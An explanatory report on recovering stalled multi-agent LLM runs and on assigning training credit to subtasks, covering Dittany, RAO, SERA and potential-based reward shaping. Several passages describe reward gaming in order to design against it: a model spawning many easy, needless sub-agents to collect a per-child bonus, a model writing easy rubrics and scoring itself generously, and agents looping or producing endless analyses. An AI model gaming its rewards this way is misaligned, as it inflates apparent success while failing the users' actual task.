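### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the current approach is not working, but simply stopping leaves the user with a broken program. The system has four main options, and the best one depends on why the approach is failing.

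If recent work made things worse, the system can restore the earlier state that did best on the whole-task check. Park and Choi's runs lost 19% of their best average result when the agent's own report was the evaluator, and this step would have recovered that loss. Restoring a state does little in the two-module case, where one module fails in every state. The parent will also repeat the same steps unless it records why it restored the earlier state.

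*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, distinguishes internal state, which software can restore or recompute, from external effects that need compensation. If a booking system has emailed customers the wrong date, restoring the files does not recall the emails, so an agent has to send a correction. The survey also covers methods that repair only the affected part of a run, or that try an alternative from an earlier state while keeping the original.

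The most direct remedy for interference is to **merge the conflicting subtasks under one node**. The parent replaces X and Y with a single subtask, "make both modules pass with the same library version". A child that changes the version back can no longer report success, so it has a reason to rewrite Y's call instead. The parent can find candidates for merging by comparing lists of changed files, since both children edited the same line of the configuration. The merged subtask is larger and allows less parallel work, and a parent that merges too readily ends up with one agent doing everything.

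If the plan leaves out a requirement, merging its subtasks won't supply it, so the root needs a new plan. The planner should receive the failed check and a list of the subtasks already tried so that it doesn't repeat the old plan. In OpenDev, the main agent can start a planning sub-agent that reads the current code but can't change it. The user then approves the new plan or sends it back for revision.

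The agent should **ask the user** when the requirements themselves conflict. If another company owns module Y and nobody may edit it, no plan can make both modules work with one version of the library, and the user has to decide what to give up. The question should describe the conflict and the choices. When OpenDev pauses, the user learns only that the agent is repeating an action, which is little to base a decision on. A system that runs overnight also needs a default for when nobody answers, such as keeping the best state and stopping.

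### How Dittany repairs a run

Dittany, Sun and colleagues' system for monitoring multi-agent applications as they run, combines several of these steps. Before the work starts, an LLM turns the user's request into a graph. Each node is a subtask with an expected result and the conditions that the result must meet, and each edge links a subtask to a later one that uses its result. Dittany also sets conditions on combinations of results, such as the total cost of a trip. Ordinary code checks these conditions where possible, and an LLM judges the rest.

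When a check fails but the existing inputs are enough, Dittany corrects or repeats the failed action. In the travel example, an agent returns a list of hotels that is cut off partway, so Dittany runs that agent again with the same route. If an input is missing or the plan is wrong, Dittany changes the graph instead. In the same example, no hotel on the list suits the family and stays within the remaining $2,280, so Dittany adds a subtask to search for more. It keeps the route and the transport, selects lodging for $1,980, and checks the new total of $2,700. Before delivering an answer, it checks the whole result against the request.

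Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 30 open-source applications with 300 tasks each, using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. They compared it with Reflexion, which reflects on a failed attempt and retries; Iterative Rollback, which returns to an earlier checkpoint; and SupervisorAgent and AgentTether, which use another model to supervise or diagnose the run.

| Method | Tasks completed correctly | Tokens used (millions) |
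|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% | 318 |
| Reflexion | 63.5% | 495 |
| Iterative Rollback | 58.2% | 431 |
| SupervisorAgent | 48.4% | 495 |
| AgentTether | 50.4% | 451 |
| Dittany, repeating or correcting actions only | 52.5% | 326 |
| Dittany, changing the graph only | 69.2% | 451 |
| Dittany, both | 84.8% | 375 |

Correcting single actions alone did worse than no repair. Most of the gain came from being able to add or change subtasks, which fits the idea that many failures come from the plan rather than one bad step. Adding single-action correction to subtask changes raised accuracy further and saved tokens, because Dittany did not have to change the graph for every small fault.

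The gain varies widely across applications. Eight applications account for about 80% of the net gain, and without repair each of them completed a third of its tasks or fewer. Some of these failures were the same omission repeated. In a stock analysis application, 279 of the 300 unrepaired reports failed a requirement about volatility. Dittany completed 276 of those tasks, compared with four for Reflexion. An explicit list of requirements clearly helps against a repeated omission, but these 279 failures are not independent tests because they are all of the same kind.

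Dittany also completed fewer tasks than Reflexion in the applications built with LangGraph (77.3% compared with 86.2%), and fewer than SupervisorAgent in those built with OpenAI's Agents SDK (69.7% compared with 77.9%). It failed 431 tasks that the applications had completed without it. Its checks missed 21% of the runs that contained a failure.

The comparison with Reflexion and Iterative Rollback is more reliable than the comparison with the other two systems, because the latter's results for 25 of the 30 applications come from different configurations and assessments. The same DeepSeek model ran the applications, made Dittany's semantic judgments and graded answers that code could not score, so some of its errors may have gone unnoticed. Part of the token count is an estimate.

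These results count correct answers and do not show how many stalls Dittany resolved. Dittany treats three assessments in a row without progress as stagnation. But as Sun and colleagues describe the rule, a newly satisfied condition counts as progress, so the two-module loop could reset the counter every round by satisfying one condition while breaking another. A condition requiring both modules to pass with the same version would still fail, and Dittany could respond by adding a subtask to rewrite Y's call, but no one has tested whether it would.

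### Useful work that does not improve the check at first

All rules based on a whole-task check face the objection that useful work may not immediately improve the result. An agent may spend an hour looking for the cause of a crash without changing any test result, even though the repair depends on what it finds. Park and Choi acknowledge that accepting only measurable gains would also block maintenance work, exploratory analysis, and changes that make things worse before they make them better.

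The repair of the two modules is an example. It takes two edits, raising the library version and rewriting Y's call:

| Order of edits | Failing modules at the start | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version first, then Y's call | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y's call first, then version | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If different children make the two edits and the system accepts only improvements, it rejects whichever edit comes first and never reaches the solution. A single child can avoid this by making both edits before the check. The system can also let children work on a separate copy of the files, check the copy when they merge it, and limit how long it may exist.

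Dittany defines progress more broadly for investigations, counting both new evidence about an unmet requirement and a verified exclusion that narrows a choice. For example, if a child shows that the database did not cause a crash, the parent has one fewer possible cause to investigate, even though the program still crashes.

An agent can produce evidence indefinitely. The web service that Park and Choi observed did this for weeks, because its rules rewarded each new analysis. Counting exclusions as progress is safer when they come from a fixed list. If the parent names six possible causes at the start, at most six exclusions can count as progress, and the parent needs a reason to add to the list later. The parent can also state in advance what it will do with each possible answer. If it would assign the same next subtask whatever the child finds, the investigation is not worth running.

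Park and Choi suggest applying the strict rule only after the outcome has been flat for some time. Until then, a run could investigate freely. Afterward, it would have to produce a change that the whole-task check can measure, or take the problem to the user. This allows groundwork while limiting how long a hierarchy can work without visible results, but Park and Choi have not tested where to set the threshold.

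## Rewarding subtasks in training

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to delegate better. The model attempts a task several times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from above-average attempts more likely.

Scoring attempts by the outcome of the root task rewards what the user wants, but success is rare on hard tasks. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail about 92% of the time (0.99⁸). No attempt is then above average, so the model learns nothing from that task.

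A single score for the whole tree also does not show which nodes helped. If one child in a tree of 40 nodes breaks a configuration file and the tree fails, the score penalizes the other 39 nodes too. If the tree succeeds despite a useless subtask, the score rewards the parent for assigning it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, distinguishes eight levels at which training could assign credit, from the whole team down to single tokens. The orchestrator's decision is the level least familiar from older research, because creating a child changes which agents exist.

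### A reward for every node

Gandhi and colleagues call their training method Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO). The same model acts at every node, so every node's experience trains the same weights. A node with task X receives the reward

R(X) = s(X) + λ × (average of s over the children of X)

where s is success at the node's own task, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating subtasks that succeed. A node without children gets no bonus. The value of s can come from a program that checks the subtask, from an LLM judge or, if neither is available, from the root's outcome. If a judge accepts a false success, the child earns the same reward as for a real one.

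Suppose a root splits its task between two children. Both children succeed, but the root task fails. With λ = 0.4, the root receives a reward of 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and each child receives 1. If the root task had also succeeded, the root would have received 1.4, and each child would still have received 1.

Training then compares each reward with a baseline, and the difference determines how strongly it encourages or discourages the node's actions. In RAO, the baseline for every node in a tree is the average root reward in the other attempts at the same root task. For the failed tree above, two extreme cases look like this:

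| The other attempts | Baseline | Root's difference | Each successful child's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root failed, children succeeded | 0.4 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Root and children succeeded | 1.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

In both rows, a child that failed would score exactly 1 point lower than one that succeeded, so the baseline doesn't make the child responsible for the root's result. Gandhi and colleagues prove that the baseline leaves the average training update unchanged, because it depends only on other attempts and not on anything the child did. The baseline also puts all nodes on the same scale and removes the need to find comparable attempts for subtasks that the model makes up anew each time.

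They also give each depth of the tree the same total weight. In a tree with one root, four children and 16 grandchildren, the grandchildren would otherwise supply 76% of the training examples.

Gandhi and colleagues recommend λ = 0 when a model already delegates enough before training. In their main experiments, they set λ to 0.4 only for Oolong-Real, where agents answer questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and to zero for the crafting game and the web research task. With λ at zero, a failed root earned nothing for its children's success, although the children still earned their own rewards.

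### What RAO achieved

Gandhi and colleagues compared recursive agents with single agents that they had also trained by reinforcement learning:

| Task | Single agent | Recursive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, all levels of difficulty | 73% solved | 96% solved |
| Crafting, hard tasks only | 20% solved | 88% solved |
| Oolong-Real | average score 0.203 | average score 0.320 |
| Web research, 50 questions | 24% solved | 40% solved |

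In crafting, the skill carried over to harder tasks. Training used only recipes with four to six levels of ingredients, while the hard tasks had seven to nine. The agents could delegate at most six levels deep in training but went as deep as ten in the tests. The single agent did not catch up even with repeated attempts, solving only 48% of the hard tasks when one success in 25 attempts was enough.

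The agents delegated deeply on some tasks, but on Oolong-Real nearly all successful runs used only one level of child agents. In web research, where each search depends on the previous one, recursive agents took 18 times as long as the single agent on questions that both answered. On a simpler task, finding one email, the recursive agents learned faster at first but had no lasting advantage.

To isolate the effect of local rewards, Gandhi and colleagues trained another version in which every node received the root's reward. After 100 training steps on the crafting game, it solved 79% of the test tasks, compared with 89% for the version with local rewards. Without the depth weighting, the two versions solved 61% and 75%, respectively.

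So local rewards helped the root task, at least in this game. But crafting suits local rewards unusually well, because a program can verify every subtask exactly, and the intermediate items a child makes go into a shared inventory, where any agent can use them for the next step of the recipe.

A second experiment on the crafting game set λ to 0.4 and changed only the delegation bonus, which rewarded the parent for the number of successful children instead of their average success. The model began to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate on the task itself fell sharply after step 40 of 50. Training remained stable when the bonus used the average.

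The average removes the incentive to create more children but not the incentive to choose easy subtasks. With λ = 0.4, a parent with one child that is certain to succeed gets the full bonus of 0.4. If it adds a necessary subtask with a 50% chance of success, the expected bonus falls to 0.3. Adding the harder subtask still increases the expected total reward if it raises the root's chance of success by more than ten percentage points, but a model that almost never solves the root task will rarely get that benefit.

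### Rewards that cannot pay for going in circles

Rewards for partial progress caused problems long before LLM agents. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that has to move along a row of four positions to a goal. Each move along the row costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move along the row towards the goal. Moving forward now earns 2 points and moving back costs 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If it can do this for long enough, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

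The same thing happened in a real experiment that Klassen quotes. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general solution, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward for a move from s to s′:

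F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), a move forward still adds 3 points, but a move back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore loses only the 2-point penalty for making two moves.

Without discounting, all the potentials in the middle of a run cancel out, and the added rewards sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). A loop that returns to its starting state therefore adds nothing, whatever its length.

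Ng and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping never changes which behaviour is optimal. Klassen's version of the proof starts from Q(s, a), the highest expected total reward after action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q gives an equation of the same form for the task with the added rewards, so the new values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action in each state stays best. Ng and colleagues also show that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added reward can make a worse behaviour optimal.

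In the two-module case, let Φ be minus the number of failing modules. Exactly one module fails after every round, so Φ stays at −1 and the shared potential gives no reward. Separate rewards for "module X passes" and "module Y passes" would give 1 point in every round.

With discounting, each round of the loop can still earn a small reward, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01. Over an endless loop, these rewards have a discounted sum of 1, the same as the potential-based reward for repairing the program in one step. The loop therefore has no advantage, and only the repair also earns the reward for completing the root task.

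### Applying a potential to delegation

The guarantee has conditions that a hierarchy of agents can easily break. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical theorem assumes a potential that does not change over time. If a parent agent adds acceptance checks during a run, the same program's potential changes.

The potential also has to be zero in every final state, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows why, since a run of T steps earns its original reward plus γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). If a run ends with 11 of 12 checks passing and its final state keeps a nonzero potential, the agent gets partial credit. This changes the objective, which may be sensible, but the theorem no longer applies.

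If the final potential is zero, the added rewards have the same undiscounted sum in every run that starts from the same state, so they make no difference to a training method that gives each run one total score. They help only if training credits individual steps, so that the model can learn which step raised the potential.

In a hierarchy, one child's work could count as a step, and the child could receive the change in potential over that step as its reward. But the theorem covers an agent that maximises the total reward over the whole run, not children that each maximise their own share. In the two-module repair, a child that rewrote Y's call first would lose a point for necessary work, because both modules would then fail.

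In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a shared potential for simulated robot arms. GPT-4o splits a task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It then writes a program that determines the current subtask from the robot's state and combines the progress on all subtasks into one number. On two of the harder tasks, robots trained with this potential succeeded nearly every time, while the baseline methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. However, a single robot performed all the subtasks, and the simulator supplied a full description of its state.

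Where nobody can write such a program, a model can learn to estimate the value of a step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes *ArCHer*, a 2024 method that trains a critic on past conversations to estimate how much reward will follow from each turn. The agent then receives these estimates as rewards. This links local credit to the expected final result, although ArCHer works with the turns of one agent and not with a tree.

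### SERA's three training signals

A reward for completing a subtask does not measure whether the parent should have created it. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends RAO with separate signals for solving, evaluating and splitting tasks. The method, SERA, uses the same model at every node, as RAO does.

The reward for solving a subtask comes from a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The parent writes the rubric before the child starts and can't change it later to fit what the child did. Afterwards, the same model scores the child's work in a separate call. For example, a rubric for preventing double bookings might give 0.7 to "the database rejects a second booking" and 0.3 to "the customer sees a clear message". A child that fully meets the first criterion and half meets the second earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5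 = 0.85. If the scorer decides that the child did not complete the subtask, the score is zero. The root's reward is instead the actual outcome of the root task.

The model could exploit this arrangement by writing easy rubrics and scoring itself generously. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues train the writing of rubrics against verified outcomes:

1. The software copies the environment at the moment of delegation and runs the same subtask eight times.
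2. A program or an outside LLM judge decides which attempts succeeded.
3. For every pair of a successful and a failed attempt, the loss is max(0, δ − s₁ + s₂), where s₁ is the successful attempt's rubric score, s₂ is the failed attempt's score and δ is a required margin.

With a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.10 when a successful attempt scores 0.85 and a failed one scores 0.75. The loss would be 0.30 if the failed attempt scored 0.95, and zero if it scored 0.50. The rubric only has to rank attempts at the same subtask correctly, so differences in difficulty between subtasks don't matter.

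The leaf-coverage reward is the training signal for splitting tasks. If the root task succeeds, each delegation receives a reward equal to the share of the tree's leaves (nodes without children) that lie below it, so a delegation with six of the tree's ten leaves below it receives 0.6. If the root task fails, every delegation receives zero.

This reward gives almost nothing for delegating a small piece of work, which is what Lyu and colleagues expect for trivial hand-offs. But a root that passes its whole task to a single child gets the maximum. All the leaves are below that one delegation, so it earns 1 if the task succeeds. A root that divides the work equally among three children earns a third for each delegation. The reward also counts leaves whether or not their work was needed.

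### Gains and ablations

Lyu and colleagues compared SERA with RAO on the crafting game and on TextWorld-Sync, a simulated kitchen in which several agents prepare several dishes. The agents share ingredients and tools, so one agent may need a knife that another is using. The root task requires all the dishes, so finishing one does not complete it. This makes the kitchen a better test of interference than the crafting game.

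| Version | Crafting | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| RAO with leaf coverage | 68.93% | 51.33% |
| RAO with rubric training, but no rubric scores as rewards | 72.47% | 45.62% |
| Untrained rubrics as rewards | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Trained rubrics as rewards | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| SERA (trained rubrics and leaf coverage) | 74.31% | 65.07% |

SERA beat RAO by an average of 5.38 points in crafting and 13.14 in the kitchen. In the kitchen, rubrics helped only when Lyu and colleagues both trained the model to write them and used them as rewards. More detailed scores are evidently not enough, since adding a reward for rubrics with widely spread scores lowered success by about nine points in another crafting test.

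Leaf coverage made almost no difference in crafting but added 4.81 points in the kitchen, entirely from the two harder levels. The reward raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.43% to 22.86% but lowered it on medium tasks from 92.57% to 84.95%. These results fit the idea that the choice of subtasks matters most when the subtasks depend on each other.

In the kitchen environment, SERA also needed only about 36,000 outside judgments, compared with RAO's 148,000, but its training took almost twice as long. All versions used the same 4-billion-parameter model. Both environments are synthetic, and each figure is an average of three training runs.

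### Credit for good work in a failed tree

In SERA, as in RAO, a node can earn a high score for its own work even when the root task fails, because it may have done exactly what its parent asked. If four child nodes complete their parts of a meal and a fifth burns the rice, giving all five a zero would discourage the good work of the four that succeeded. It would also leave the model with little to learn from early in training, when most trees fail.

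SERA corrects for this at the parent's level by giving decisions to delegate no reward from leaf coverage, although the children can still earn credit for execution in a failed tree. The following table applies these rewards to the two-module case, comparing four rounds of the loop with a repair in which one child raises the library version and another rewrites Y's call. Every child completes its subtask.

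| Reward | Four rounds of the loop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Root's outcome for every node | 0 for each node | 1 for each node |
| RAO, λ = 0 | root 0, each child 1 | root 1, each child 1 |
| RAO, λ = 0.4 | root 0.4, each child 1 | root 1.4, each child 1 |
| SERA's leaf coverage | 0 for each delegation | 0.5 for each delegation |
| Shared potential, no discounting | 0 in total | 1 in total |

RAO gives the children the same reward in both cases, so only the root's reward is higher for the repair. That is enough if at least one attempt finds the repair. If all eight attempts loop, the root's reward is the same in each, so it provides no training signal. The children's rewards are still above the baseline, so training would make the one-line version change more likely the next time a subtask requires it.

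SERA's rubrics would help only if the parent included a criterion such as "module Y still passes". The ranking loss does not train the parent to include one, because that loss compares the rubric with the verified result of the subtask, not of the root task.

However, neither RAO nor SERA's leaf coverage gives the root more reward for a longer loop. RAO averages over the children, so the root gets no more for 40 successful rounds than for four, and leaf coverage gives no reward until the root task succeeds. A bonus for each successful child would grow with the loop, from 1.6 for four successful rounds to 16 for 40 at λ = 0.4.

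### Do local rewards cause stalls?

Local credit trains a model to carry out the subtask it receives, while root credit trains it to choose which subtasks are worth assigning. Learning from root credit is slow because successes may be rare and one score covers many decisions. A model needs both skills, and the method with the best results on the kitchen tasks trained them separately.

The experiment with a bonus for each successful child is the strongest evidence of harm. It shows that a badly designed local reward can increase the number of successful subtasks while lowering the root task's success rate. Gandhi and colleagues measured the number of sub-agents, the training time and the success rate, but they did not record whether individual runs continued without progress. Fixed limits on depth and steps would have ended any stall.

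None of the other experiments shows that local rewards cause stalls. In fact, agents with local rewards completed more root tasks than agents with only the root's reward. But local rewards do permit stalls, because under the formulas a child in a stalled run can earn as much as a child in a successful one.

The kitchen could be a better test because a program can read its shared state after every subtask. In some of its tasks, agents compete for the only knife or stove. Lyu and colleagues report success by difficulty but not by type of conflict, and do not report how many subtasks succeeded in the trees that failed.
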